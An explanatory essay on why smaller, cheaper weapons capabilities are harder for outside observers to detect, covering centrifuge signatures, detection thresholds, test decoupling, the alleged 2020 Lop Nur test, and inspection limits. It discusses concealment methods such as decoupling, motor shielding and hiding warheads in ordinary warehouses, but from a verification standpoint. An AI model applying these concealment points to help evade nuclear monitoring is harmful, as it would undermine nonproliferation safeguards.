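# How shrinking the size and cost of dangerous capabilities makes them harder for outsiders to detect

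## Footprints, signatures and outside observers

The gaseous diffusion plant that the United States built at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War covered forty-four acres and employed some 12,000 people at its peak. A modern centrifuge hall that can enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, as Kemp wrote in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014).

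Outsiders who want to know whether a country is building weapons have long relied in part on signs of a large project, such as big buildings, heavy power use, emissions, equipment orders and a sizeable workforce. When engineers get the same result from something smaller and cheaper, those signs weaken, and outsiders may miss a programme that they would once have found. The classic case is uranium enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear explosion, above its natural level. The problem also arises for nuclear tests, biological and chemical weapons, and the training of large AI systems. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how much of the nuclear experience would carry over to AI.

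### What a capability needs and what it gives off

The footprint of a capability is what it requires: physical size, energy, money, staff, purchases and time. Time matters because a programme that runs for ten years has more chances to go wrong than one that runs for one. These requirements do not all shrink together. Fewer machines need less floor space and power, but they take longer to make the same quantity of material. In Kemp's comparison, the workforce falls from thousands to a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians, but they still have to get training and parts from somewhere.

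Footprints also differ between the stages of a single programme. In *Explained*, a 2018 MIT News interview, Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that producing plutonium or highly enriched uranium takes many people and a long time. Once a state has the material, it can assemble a weapon in an office building or a large kitchen, and discovery is then close to impossible. This is why international controls concentrate on producing the material, the stage with the largest footprint.

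A signature is an observable trace of an activity. ODNI's *MASINT* (2022), a primer from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, says that anything that vibrates, makes a sound, leaves a trace, or gets hot or cold may have a usable signature. A reactor making plutonium heats the air or a river and leaks small amounts of radioactive xenon and krypton. Orders for unusual materials are also signatures, and so is secrecy. *Uranium Signatures*, a survey of the signs of enrichment plants, lists unexplained guards or military reinforcements around an industrial site among the signs an observer might notice from overhead.

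The guards show why footprint and signature need separate names. They are there because the owner wants to protect something, however small it is.

Many signatures are ambiguous because the underlying activity has both civilian and weapons uses. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make weapon material after their operators rearrange them. Purchases of ordinary goods can be ambiguous too. Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, between 2002 and 2006. Syria later told inspectors that the barite was for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. According to Baker, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, cited this discrepancy in a report concluding that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor. The purchase alone would have proved little,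 but the mismatch between the two explanations made it suspicious.

### From activity to accepted conclusion

Several steps lie between an activity and a finding that the rest of the world accepts. The activity has to produce a signature. The signature has to reach a sensor, which may be a satellite, an air sampler or a person. An analyst has to recognise it in the data, and the analyst's conclusion then has to persuade people who did not do the analysis. If each link holds with some probability, given that the earlier ones have held, the chance of an accepted finding is the product of the four:

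P(accepted finding) = p(signature) × p(sensor) × p(analyst) × p(acceptance)

Even if each of the four links is at 0.8, their product is only about 0.41. A smaller footprint mainly affects the first two links. The other two depend on skill, trust and politics, and can fail as easily for a very large programme as for a small one.

Uranium enrichment shows how detection can fail at its early steps. Plants seldom leak uranium gas, and any that escapes forms two products. One, hydrofluoric acid, reacts with the first soil or wall it touches. The other, a dust called uranyl fluoride, comes only from uranium processing. Kemp wanted to build detectors for this dust that would be cheap enough to scatter across a country, but he described the sensitivity required as exceedingly high. The obstacle for existing techniques is permission. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Toward Nuclear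 Disarmament* (2021), the IAEA was not using wide-area environmental sampling, the collection of air, water or soil across a region, and could not start until its Board of Governors approved the method.

Even when data arrive, there can be too much for analysts to examine. The same German volume warns that so many satellites now photograph the Earth that analysts can no longer inspect scenes one by one and need software to flag changes. For nuclear tests, the National Academies described the difficulty as distinguishing an explosion from earthquakes, quarry blasts and undersea eruptions.

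The last step is political, because leaders must decide whether ambiguous evidence amounts to a violation and whether it matters. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 report by the US Congressional Research Service, calls this step evaluation and separates it from the analysis of data. Even when an intelligence agency is right, outsiders may distrust it or its evidence. Baker points out that satellite images can be ambiguous and that documents from a national intelligence agency might be fake.

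### Three kinds of outside observer

An outside observer is anyone trying to detect a programme without its owner's full cooperation. These observers include foreign intelligence services, international inspectors and independent analysts, who differ mainly in what they may look at and whom they can persuade.

Intelligence services have the widest reach. They recruit spies, intercept communications, follow trade in sensitive equipment and operate national technical means. These are a state's own remote monitoring systems, such as satellites and seismic stations, which it uses without the other side's permission. Article XII of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, as Krepon quotes it, has the United States and the Soviet Union each use the means "at its disposal" to check compliance. The first strategic arms agreements had no other formal verification, because the Soviet Union feared that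 inspections would be a cover for espionage. The Congressional Research Service notes that states would run these systems with or without a treaty. A treaty can add a promise not to jam the satellites or hide missiles under nets.

International inspectors see only part of a country, but they can see inside buildings. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and material accounting, together called safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. States without nuclear weapons accept safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Each state declares what nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors then count, weigh and sample it, seal containers and install cameras. According to the agency's glossary of safeguards terms (IAEA, 2022), safeguards provide "credible" rather than absolute assurance and aim to deter misuse through the risk of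 early detection.

How far inspectors can go beyond the declared sites depends on what the state has signed. The basic agreement covers all nuclear material in principle, but it gives inspectors little power to investigate a suspected hidden plant. After Iraq came close to a weapon by using secret facilities, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol of 1997, which lets inspectors visit almost any location in the country and swab surfaces for particles of nuclear material. The IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force in June 2025, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol. Even with those powers, Baker found, the agency learns of suspect sites mainly through voluntary tips from national intelligence services. It has no comprehensive method of its own for finding hidden plants. The intelligence services also need the inspectors, who can turn a tip into evidence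 that other governments will believe.

Independent analysts, such as university researchers, institutes and journalists, have no right to enter sites. They work from public records and commercial satellite images, and they can publish what they find. For example, the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a private research group in Washington, complained that the IAEA was giving member states little more than a list of Iranian sites "affected by the attacks" and was leaving out its observations of known centrifuge factories.

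Those attacks, which Israel and the United States began in June 2025, show how much detection depends on access. Before them, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. The agency then withdrew its staff, and Iran suspended cooperation. A year later, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reported that the agency could give no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. Its last estimate included 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 per cent, enough for about ten weapons by the agency's measure of 25 kg of uranium-235 each. The sensors had not got worse. Commercial satellite images, which a private institute could also use, showed the agency regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the material. The agency asked to inspect the site, and Iran refused. In November 2026,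 inspectors still could not verify the stockpile's location or condition, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

Kemp said in his interview that the most powerful insights into Iran's programme had come from traditional intelligence, not from inspections. Intelligence is better at learning that an undisclosed site exists, but outsiders still need inspections because only inspectors with access can determine how many kilograms of material are in a particular room.

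### Four levels of detection

Detecting something can mean establishing that it exists, locating it, identifying its purpose, or doing all of this in time to act, and these tasks differ in difficulty. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) similarly lists detection, location, identification, characterization and attribution as separate capabilities for nuclear tests.

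With the dust sensors that Kemp proposed, an observer would go through these levels one at a time. A sensor would detect uranyl fluoride, which would show that somebody upwind is processing uranium. Analysts would then run weather data backwards to estimate where the dust came from, perhaps to within a few buildings or a couple of city blocks. Finally, inspectors would ask to look inside. Each stage is slower and costs more than the one before, and each can fail separately.

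Observers do not always reach the levels in order. The IAEA knows the purpose of Iran's IFEP enrichment plant because Iran declared it, but does not know precisely where the plant is. At the Isfahan tunnels, the agency knows the location and can see activity, but cannot tell what the vehicles are carrying.

The United States has called a treaty effectively verifiable if it expects to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond. The IAEA applies the same idea at declared sites, which it inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, to catch a diversion before the state could finish a weapon. Baker reports that critics think these intervals are outdated because enrichment is faster now than when the agency set them. For the most sensitive material at declared sites, the agency also aims for at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion.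 It has no comparable figure for undeclared sites, where much of the evidence comes from espionage, whose chance of success nobody can quantify.

### The claim and its assumptions

This section tests the claim that detection becomes less likely as the footprint of a given harm shrinks. It compares large and small ways of producing the same output, such as one bomb's worth of uranium a year.

Expert opinion on uranium enrichment favours the claim that smaller, cheaper capabilities are harder for outsiders to detect. Kemp argued in 2014 that the properties of centrifuges make a clandestine programme "enormously difficult" to detect, and an IAEA study of environmental sampling, summarised in the German volume, ranked centrifuge plants as the hardest nuclear facilities to find. But the claim holds in general only if three things are true.

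Some signatures, such as heat and power use, probably shrink with a facility's footprint because they follow directly from the work its machines do. Others, such as guards and secrecy, need not shrink, and a distinctive chemical may reveal a small plant if a sensor is close enough.

Smaller footprints make a capability harder to detect only if sensors do not improve as fast as footprints shrink. The Department of Energy describes the main enrichment building at Oak Ridge as the largest in the world when it was completed, and says planners counted on an isolated valley to keep the project secret. Military satellite reconnaissance began only in 1960. A plant of that size would be conspicuous today, so the odds of discovering the same footprint can vary greatly with who is looking and when.

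Shrinking a capability makes it harder to detect only if no other trace replaces the ones that disappear. A small plant still needs skilled people, any of whom may talk, and what they know doesn't depend on the plant's size. In November 2026 the US State Department was offering $20 million, and possible relocation, for information about Iran's nuclear work.

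## How signal strength and distance limit detection

A plant's heat signature weakens in proportion to its size, but not every signature does. The magnetic field of its motors, for example, is so faint at any size that shrinking the plant makes little difference to an outside observer. Comparing the two signatures requires knowing how strong each must be for observers to treat it as real, and how quickly each fades with distance.

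### Setting a detection threshold

Sensors record something even when there is nothing to find. A seismometer, for instance, picks up traffic and ocean waves. The average level of these readings is called the background, and individual readings fluctuate around it. Observers therefore have to choose a detection threshold, the weakest signal they will treat as real. If they set it high, they will miss real activity, but if they set it low, ordinary fluctuations will cause false alarms, in which they flag an innocent site or event as suspect.

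In *SNIF*, Lasserre, Fechner and colleagues (2010) studied how to detect nuclear reactors that a state has kept secret. Reactors emit enormous numbers of neutrinos, particles that pass through almost any material. The reactor's owner cannot block them, but nearly all of them pass through detectors as well. The team therefore proposed a detector holding 138,000 tons of liquid that would flash on the rare occasions when a neutrino struck a hydrogen nucleus. A crew would take it by supertanker to the waters off a suspect region and sink it there for about six months. This was a design study, and the team expected "formidable obstacles" to putting it into practice.

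The background here comes mainly from ordinary power stations, whose neutrinos are identical to those from a secret reactor. Lasserre and colleagues simulated 201 power stations and calculated the average number of events, b, that they would cause in the detector. Even if that average is exactly right, the actual count varies by chance, typically by about √b. The calculated average may also be wrong by some amount σ, for instance because a station ran harder than its operator reported. Together these give a typical fluctuation of √(b + σ²).

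Observers then decide how often they will tolerate a false alarm. That decision fixes a multiplier, k, taken from the normal distribution: about 1.28 if they accept a false alarm in 10 per cent of cases, and about 2.33 if they accept 1 per cent. The threshold is

L = k × √(b + σ²)

and observers report a secret reactor if the count exceeds b by more than L. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10 to 1 per cent nearly doubles the signal they need.

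One of the team's simulations put a 300-megawatt reactor on a peninsula, with four detectors counting neutrinos for a year. At the nearest detector, 209 km away, the expected background was 643 events, and the threshold for raising the alarm was 54 events above that. The reactor would add 101 events on average. The simulated count was 749, 106 above the background, so observers would have raised the alarm. At the farthest detector, 286 km away, the reactor would add only 52 events on average, just short of the threshold of 53. The simulated count there was one event below the background, so observers would have reported nothing.

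A real signal equal to the threshold therefore goes undetected about half the time, because chance is as likely to push the count down as up. To limit missed reactors to 10 per cent as well, the signal must be about twice the threshold, or roughly 110 events a year in this example.

Watching for longer helps only up to a point. As events accumulate, chance fluctuations grow more slowly than the signal, but an error in the predicted background grows as fast as the signal. With 3,000 background events, chance fluctuations are about 55 events, but a prediction that is 3 per cent too low is off by 90.

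Physics largely determines the background, but governments have to decide which errors to accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the negotiations of early 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspecting suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. These numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, not seismology. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

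### From a threshold to a distance

Neutrinos spread out in all directions, so the number reaching a detector falls with the square of the distance. If a reactor of power P causes c × P / R² events at distance R, where c depends on the detector and the observing time, the signal stays above the threshold L out to a distance of

R = √(c × P / L)

The detector would have an even chance of detecting the reactor on the peninsula from about 286 km, and a 90 per cent chance from about 200 km. The detection distance grows with the square root of the reactor's power, so observers would have to be about half as far away to find a reactor a quarter as powerful. This relationship is approximate because some neutrinos change into types the detector cannot register before they reach it, and the share that do so varies over the first 250 km or so.

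The distance also depends on where the detector is. Lasserre and colleagues calculated that a detector would register fewer than 500 background events in six months in the southern hemisphere, but more than 1,000 near the clusters of power stations in Europe, Japan and North America. Depth matters too, because seawater screens out cosmic rays. With a moderate background, a detector deeper than 1,500 metres could reveal a 300-megawatt reactor up to 300 km away in six months, but one at 600 metres could reveal it only up to 200 km away.

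The same reasoning works for other signatures. If a signature's strength grows with the facility's size raised to the power p and falls with distance raised to the power q, then its maximum detection distance grows with size raised to the power p/q. For neutrinos, p is 1 and q is 2.

### The magnetic field of a centrifuge plant

The alternating current in the electric motor of each centrifuge in an enrichment plant produces a magnetic field outside the motor. Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, calculated how far away a sensor could detect that field from a plant with 1,000 Pakistani P-2 centrifuges, enough to make about 25 kg of 90 per cent enriched uranium a year. Such a plant would occupy about 500 square metres and use about 200 kilowatts, so it would be very hard to find in satellite images.

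Habib treated each motor as a small loop of wire carrying an alternating current. At distances of a few kilometres, which are short compared with the wavelength, the loop's field falls with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts the field to an eighth.

To test the model, Habib measured the field of a computer-fan motor at distances of up to 28 cm. At the larger distances, the field fell as the inverse 2.9th power of distance, close to the predicted inverse cube. The measurements also implied that the motor's coil had about 600 turns. Habib then took the motor apart and counted between 550 and 650.

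Adding machines strengthens the field less than one might expect. The motors do not run in step with one another, so their fields partly cancel, and the total grows only with the square root of their number. Ten times as many centrifuges produce a field about 3.2 times as strong. For N machines at distance R, then,

field strength ∝ √N / R³

and the distance at which the field drops to the threshold grows with the sixth root of N. A tenfold increase in the number of machines should extend the range by a factor of only about 1.47.

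Most of the background noise at these frequencies comes from lightning, with some 2,000 thunderstorms in progress around the world at any time. Habib used noise measurements from California and Colorado that differed about tenfold, assumed that filtering would remove most of the noise, and required a signal twice as strong as what remained for detection. At the quieter level, the calculated detection range for unshielded motors was about 1.4 km for 100 machines, 2.1 km for 1,000 and 3.1 km for 10,000. Each tenfold increase in machines extends the range by a factor of about 1.5, as the sixth-root rule predicts. At the noisier level, the ranges were 650 metres, 1 km and 1.4 km.

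Habib also considered the electric field. It falls only with the square of the distance, so its range should grow with the fourth root of the number of machines. The ranges he gives for the quieter level, about 350 metres, 600 metres and 1.1 km, fit that rule. But the electric signal is harder to pick up, so its range is shorter at all three sizes.

| Signature | Growth with size | Fall with distance | Range left after a tenfold cut in size |
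|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrinos from a reactor | In proportion to power | Square | 32% |
| Electric field of centrifuge motors | Square root of the number of machines | Square | 56% |
| Magnetic field of centrifuge motors | Square root of the number of machines | Cube | 68% |

Habib's figures above assume unshielded motors. A metal casing around the motor shortens the detection range to a few hundred metres or less, and to under ten metres in the worst case Habib calculated.

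Even without shielding, the magnetic field is of little use for searching a whole country. A sensor with a range of 2.1 km covers about 14 square kilometres, so a country the size of Iran, some 1.6 million square kilometres, would need more than 100,000 sensors. If the plant had ten times as many machines, observers would still need more than 50,000. Because the field is faint at every scale, building a smaller plant makes it only slightly harder to detect magnetically. Measuring the field could still help observers who already suspect a particular site and can get close. The chemical and particle traces of enrichment have their own limits, which are covered in the account of how uranium plants shrank.

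Heat, by contrast, is roughly proportional to the power a plant uses. At Habib's figure of 200 watts per machine, 10,000 centrifuges give off about 2 megawatts and 100 give off about 20 kilowatts. A satellite passes at the same height whatever the plant's size, so cutting the power a hundredfold also cuts the heat signal a hundredfold.

A smaller building also fills less of an image. In a thermal image with pixels 100 metres across, a plant of 500 square metres takes up a twentieth of a pixel, and the rest of that pixel records the surroundings. Shrinking a plant can therefore take its heat signal from far above the detection threshold to far below it.

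### Underground nuclear tests

An underground nuclear explosion sends seismic waves through the rock. Seismologists describe their strength by magnitude, a scale on which each whole unit stands for ten times as much ground motion. Magnitude rises with the logarithm of the explosive yield. One commonly used formula for explosions in hard rock is

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield)

with the yield in kilotons, or thousands of tonnes of TNT. A one-kiloton test has a magnitude of about 4.5, a 100-tonne test about 3.7 and a 10-tonne test about 3.0. Each tenfold cut in yield takes off 0.75, which means about 5.6 times less ground motion. The constants vary with the rock and the region, and they come from tests far larger than 10 tonnes, so the formula is less certain for very small ones.

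The weaker the signal, the more natural events resemble it. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, and at small magnitudes, mine and quarry blasts add to the total. A small enough test can therefore be detectable above the noise at a nearby station and still look like one of many ordinary events.

The main network for detecting nuclear tests is the International Monitoring System, which the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) built to police the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear explosions. In February 2026, the CTBTO (2026) said that 307 of the 337 planned facilities were running and that the network could detect tests equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima yield. By the formula above, 500 tonnes corresponds to a magnitude of about 4.2.

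The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, and in 2023 Baker found no known major failure in its record. This record shows how well the network detects tests that are large enough to register, but not whether it has missed smaller ones that no government announced.

One way seismologists can lower the detection threshold is to combine recordings from a group of sensors. The group is more sensitive than a single sensor by a factor of up to the square root of the number of sensors (Kitov 2026, *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*). Sixteen sensors together are up to four times as sensitive as one, though somewhat less in practice.

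A larger gain, about tenfold, comes from comparing new recordings with those of an earlier event at nearly the same place. The standard method detects only a sudden rise in energy, whereas this comparison detects a wave of a particular shape. Because it needs an earlier event nearby, it works best at old test sites. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2020 report in which two experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that such recordings might reveal new tests at known sites down to a few tons or less.

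A state can also weaken the signal without making the explosion smaller by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, so that less of the energy enters the rock as seismic waves. Seismologists call this decoupling. According to Liang, the National Research Council's 2012 study of the test ban put the largest reduction on record at a factor of 70, in a salt dome. For harder rock, it gave an expected factor of 20 to 40, which by the formula lowers the magnitude by about 1.0 to 1.2. The study also described the uncertain size of the reduction as a difficult technical challenge. A larger cavity also requires more digging, which may be visible from above.

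### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

US Under Secretary of State for Arms Control DiNanno (2026) told the Conference on Disarmament on 6 February 2026 that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide such tests. He also said China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China rejected the accusation as "completely groundless" and called it a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing, which President Trump had announced in October 2025.

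Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, released the supporting data eleven days later. According to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away at Lop Nur, China's main test site. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". The formula above gives a yield of about 5 tonnes for that magnitude, if the explosion was not decoupled.

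*Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) reports that NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, estimated the yield of the alleged test at 3 to 15 tonnes. The top of that range is 3 per cent of the smallest yield that the international network can reliably identify.

The CTBTO's public statements changed as the allegation developed. In October 2025, the CTBTO (2025) said its system "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". On the day of DiNanno's speech, it said the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. On 17 February, the CTBTO (2026) added that the network had recorded "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart", at 09:18 UTC. Both were far below 500 tonnes, and the CTBTO could not assess their cause with confidence from those data alone.

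Osugi found it unclear why the organisation had not mentioned the two events at first. Both statements can still be true, because a station can record a signal too weak for analysts to identify. In *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, the organisation's head, Floyd (2026), told the Geneva conference on 23 February that the system registers extremely small events but that nobody can confidently determine the origin of every one.

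NORSAR's seismologists found some evidence of an explosion in the 2020 signal, which had strong compressional waves compared with its shear waves. An explosion makes strong compressional waves because it pushes outwards in all directions, whereas an earthquake usually makes stronger shear waves because rock slides along a fault. But the signal was weak, and NORSAR had a good recording from only one station, which left the location uncertain. Small earthquakes can produce the same pattern under those conditions, so NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

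Stronger signals make events easier to identify. When an event of magnitude 4.8 occurred near the test site in February 2022, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, could compare its waves with those of past earthquakes and nuclear tests, and found that they looked more like those of the earthquakes. Ground motion at magnitude 4.8 is more than a hundred times stronger than at 2.75.

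Kitov re-examined June 2020 by reprocessing three days of data from the international network, using templates of past events. He set each station's threshold low enough to allow about one detection a minute, and kept only detections that matched arrivals at other stations. He found 30 small events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC, which suggested mining and other industrial work. Kitov did not identify any of the 30 as a nuclear test.

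The network's routine reviewed list for the region contained only one event that day, at 10:38 UTC with a magnitude of 3.87, which he considered too strong to mistake for a secret test. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington found what appears to be the same event, about 200 km from the test site, in US records. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* reports that satellite images neither supported nor disproved the allegation.

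*China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, published in August 2026 by the German research institute SWP, makes the most detailed case for taking the allegation seriously. It reports a US estimate of 10 tonnes, which would mean a true yield of 200 to 400 tonnes if the explosion was decoupled. SWP interprets the two signals as an explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity, and argues that a yield that large points to a nuclear explosion because permitted experiments release far less energy.

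That argument is partly circular, because the yield is large only if one assumes that China used decoupling. The published coordinates of the two events are also about 60 km apart, and Osugi puts them more than 100 km from the test site. Locations for such weak events may be badly wrong, so these distances do not rule out a collapse, but they do not support one either. SWP itself called the evidence inconclusive, but advised Germany to take seriously the possibility that China had broken the norm against testing.

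More data could narrow the possibilities. Radioactive particles or gases from the event would be direct evidence of a nuclear explosion, but no one had announced finding any when Osugi wrote in March. The treaty would let inspectors visit a suspect site, but it has not entered into force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it, including China and the United States, have not done so.

According to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*, the United States set off chemical explosives and radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel on 30 September 2026 to improve its ability to recognise a decoupled explosion.

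## Telling a small facility from ordinary buildings

The seismic signal from Lop Nur in June 2020 was hard to interpret partly because small earthquakes and mine blasts produce similar signals. Small weapons plants can be hard to identify for the same reason. A satellite may photograph one clearly, but analysts may still overlook it because thousands of ordinary buildings look much the same. The smaller the plant is, the more of these similar buildings there are.

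In 2005, the National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* described two ways of making enough material for about ten bombs a year. A reactor producing plutonium would give off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, which infrared sensors on satellites could detect. A plant enriching uranium would need about 10,000 centrifuges, 10,000 square metres of floor and 300 kilowatts of electricity, comparable to many large commercial and industrial buildings. Even the 2 megawatts implied by Habib's figures would be an ordinary load for a factory.

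### How lookalikes swamp a good test

Some hypothetical numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that a country has one secret plant, and that analysts have a test that flags 90 per cent of real plants and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent buildings. If the plant is one of 100 candidates, the test has a 0.9 chance of flagging it and will flag, on average, 0.99 of the 99 innocent buildings. The chance that any given alarm is right is then

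0.9 / (0.9 + 0.99) ≈ 48%

Now suppose that the plant is smaller, so that 10,000 buildings could house it. The test will flag about 100 innocent buildings, and the chance that an alarm is right becomes

0.9 / (0.9 + 99.99) ≈ 0.9%

The test works as well as before and is just as likely to flag the plant. But the analysts now have about 100 flagged buildings and no reason to suspect one more than another.

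A second sign helps a great deal if it is independent of the first, meaning that an innocent building that sets off one test is no more likely than any other innocent building to set off the second. With the same error rates, the real plant shows both signs with probability 0.81, and only about one of the 9,999 innocent buildings does, so an alarm based on both signs is right about 45 per cent of the time. However, requiring both signs raises the chance of missing the plant from 10 per cent to 19 per cent.

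Each independent sign multiplies the odds that a building is the plant by 90 if it has a 90 per cent chance of appearing at the plant and a 1 per cent chance of appearing at an ordinary building. An alarm based on one sign is more likely to be right than wrong only if there are fewer than about 90 lookalikes. With two signs, the limit is about 8,100.

Independent signs are hard to find. A cold-storage warehouse uses a lot of electricity and therefore gives off a lot of heat, so measuring its heat adds little information once its power use is known. If half of the ordinary buildings that set off the first test also set off the second, about 50 would remain, and an alarm based on both tests would be right less than 2 per cent of the time.

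The example also assumes that a secret plant exists. If analysts think there is only a 10 per cent chance of one, the 45 per cent falls to about 7 per cent.

Inspectors can find out whether a suspect building is used for enrichment by going inside. The National Academies judged that samples from the building would very probably reveal any significant enrichment, but expected such inspections to be few. Cost is one reason. *Verification Technologies* (1990), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, estimated that preparing American sites for possible Soviet inspections under a new arms treaty might cost a few hundred million dollars for some tens of sites and could cost tens of billions for many hundreds. A test that produces 100 false alarms is therefore expensive to follow up, even where the other government agrees to inspections.

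### Dual-use equipment

Shrinking a plant increases the number of candidate buildings, and dual-use equipment, which has both civilian and weapons purposes, increases the share of innocent buildings that look suspicious. The number of false alarms is the product of these two numbers, so small size and dual-use equipment reinforce each other. If the test in the example wrongly flagged 10 per cent of innocent buildings, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms among 10,000 candidates, and only one alarm in about 1,100 would be correct.

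Nearly all military technology has some civilian use, but political scientists have found that two properties determine how much this complicates arms control. Distinguishability is how easily observers can tell whether a state is using a technology for military or civilian purposes. It depends on the technology's physical properties, whether its military and civilian versions are developed differently, how states deploy them, and how quickly a state could convert one into the other. Integration is how widely and deeply armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends partly on its unit cost.

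Low distinguishability means that observers need more information to catch a violation. High integration makes inspections riskier for the state that hosts them, because inspectors may learn about other weapons or commercial secrets. The two properties together give four situations:

| | Niche technology | Widely integrated technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range missiles from the 1970s) | States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections (warships) |
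| **Hard to distinguish** | States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them (production of nuclear material) | States need intrusive inspections and will not accept them (anti-satellite weapons from the 1970s) |

Long-range missiles are easy to tell from space rockets, but this was not always so. In 1964, the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. Because Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch facilities, Washington asked to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in hardened silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Satellites had also improved by then, and both governments had become more interested in managing nuclear risks. But a US intelligence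 estimate from 1971 attributed the change to the visible differences between the two kinds of rocket, which suggests that being able to tell them apart mattered in its own right.

Anti-satellite weapons are hard to tell from ordinary spacecraft, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused, but struggled to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections intrusive enough to help would reveal too much about American military and civilian systems. Three rounds of talks failed. Worsening relations may have contributed, but the first round stalled before the Soviet invasion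 of Afghanistan, in the same year that the two governments signed a treaty limiting missiles.

Only two of the 24 weapon technologies in the comparison ever fell into the easiest category, so it is better evidence about what makes agreement difficult than about what makes it likely.

Observers tell military equipment from civilian partly by its size, so shrinking a technology may remove a distinguishing mark. Cheaper equipment also spreads to more users, as happened with drones, and the more places use it, the more an inspector might learn by visiting one. A government then has more reason to refuse a visit that would resolve an ambiguous alarm.

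Weapons manufacturing may also be getting harder to spot. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, expect 3D printing and computer-controlled machine tools to reduce a weapons programme's need for conspicuous factories. Commercial demand is spreading these tools quickly, so owning them would be weak evidence of a firm's purpose.

### Hidden warheads

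Finished nuclear weapons are much harder to find than the plants that make their material. The National Academies estimated that a house-sized building could hold hundreds of weapons. Existing nuclear storage bunkers are distinctive and easy to identify from satellites, but a state hiding warheads could use an ordinary warehouse.

The warheads give off radiation, but detectors can pick it up only within about 100 metres, even when the warheads are unshielded. Each detector covers about three hectares, so searching a city of 500 square kilometres would take about 16,000 of them. From a distance, a warehouse with warheads produces almost the same readings as one without. No remote test comes close to the 90-to-1 ratio in the example above, and adding more such tests would hardly help.

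Inspectors can instead compare their estimate of how much nuclear material a state has produced with how much it declares. The National Academies put the uncertainty in such accounts at at least 2 per cent for plutonium and 4 per cent for highly enriched uranium. In their example, inspectors estimate a stock of 100 tons to within 2 tons either way. A state that hid 0.4 tons would have a 94 per cent chance of escaping notice. Under the same assumptions, a state that hid 2 tons would have a chance of about 50 per cent.

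On this basis, the study estimated that Russia could probably hide material for several hundred weapons and China for one or two dozen, while India, Pakistan and Israel could hide enough for one or two at most. These estimates reflect 2005 stockpiles. Contrary to the usual pattern, larger programmes can hide more because their accounting errors are larger.

The study concluded that secret production was much more likely to be discovered than hidden warheads, and that a state taking part in a system of detailed declarations and inspections was very unlikely to be able to run a complete secret weapons programme over time without being found out. But the possibility that the state had hidden a significant number of warheads might remain for many years, perhaps several decades.

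### Missile silos and cruise missiles

Strategic arms control ran into the same difference between large and small objects. Satellites can count missile silos because they are big and fixed. Thomas (1989) pointed out in *Verification of Limits on Long-range Nuclear SLCMs* that satellites can also count the launch tubes on a ballistic missile submarine during its construction. They cannot count sea-launched cruise missiles (SLCMs), which fly like small pilotless aircraft.

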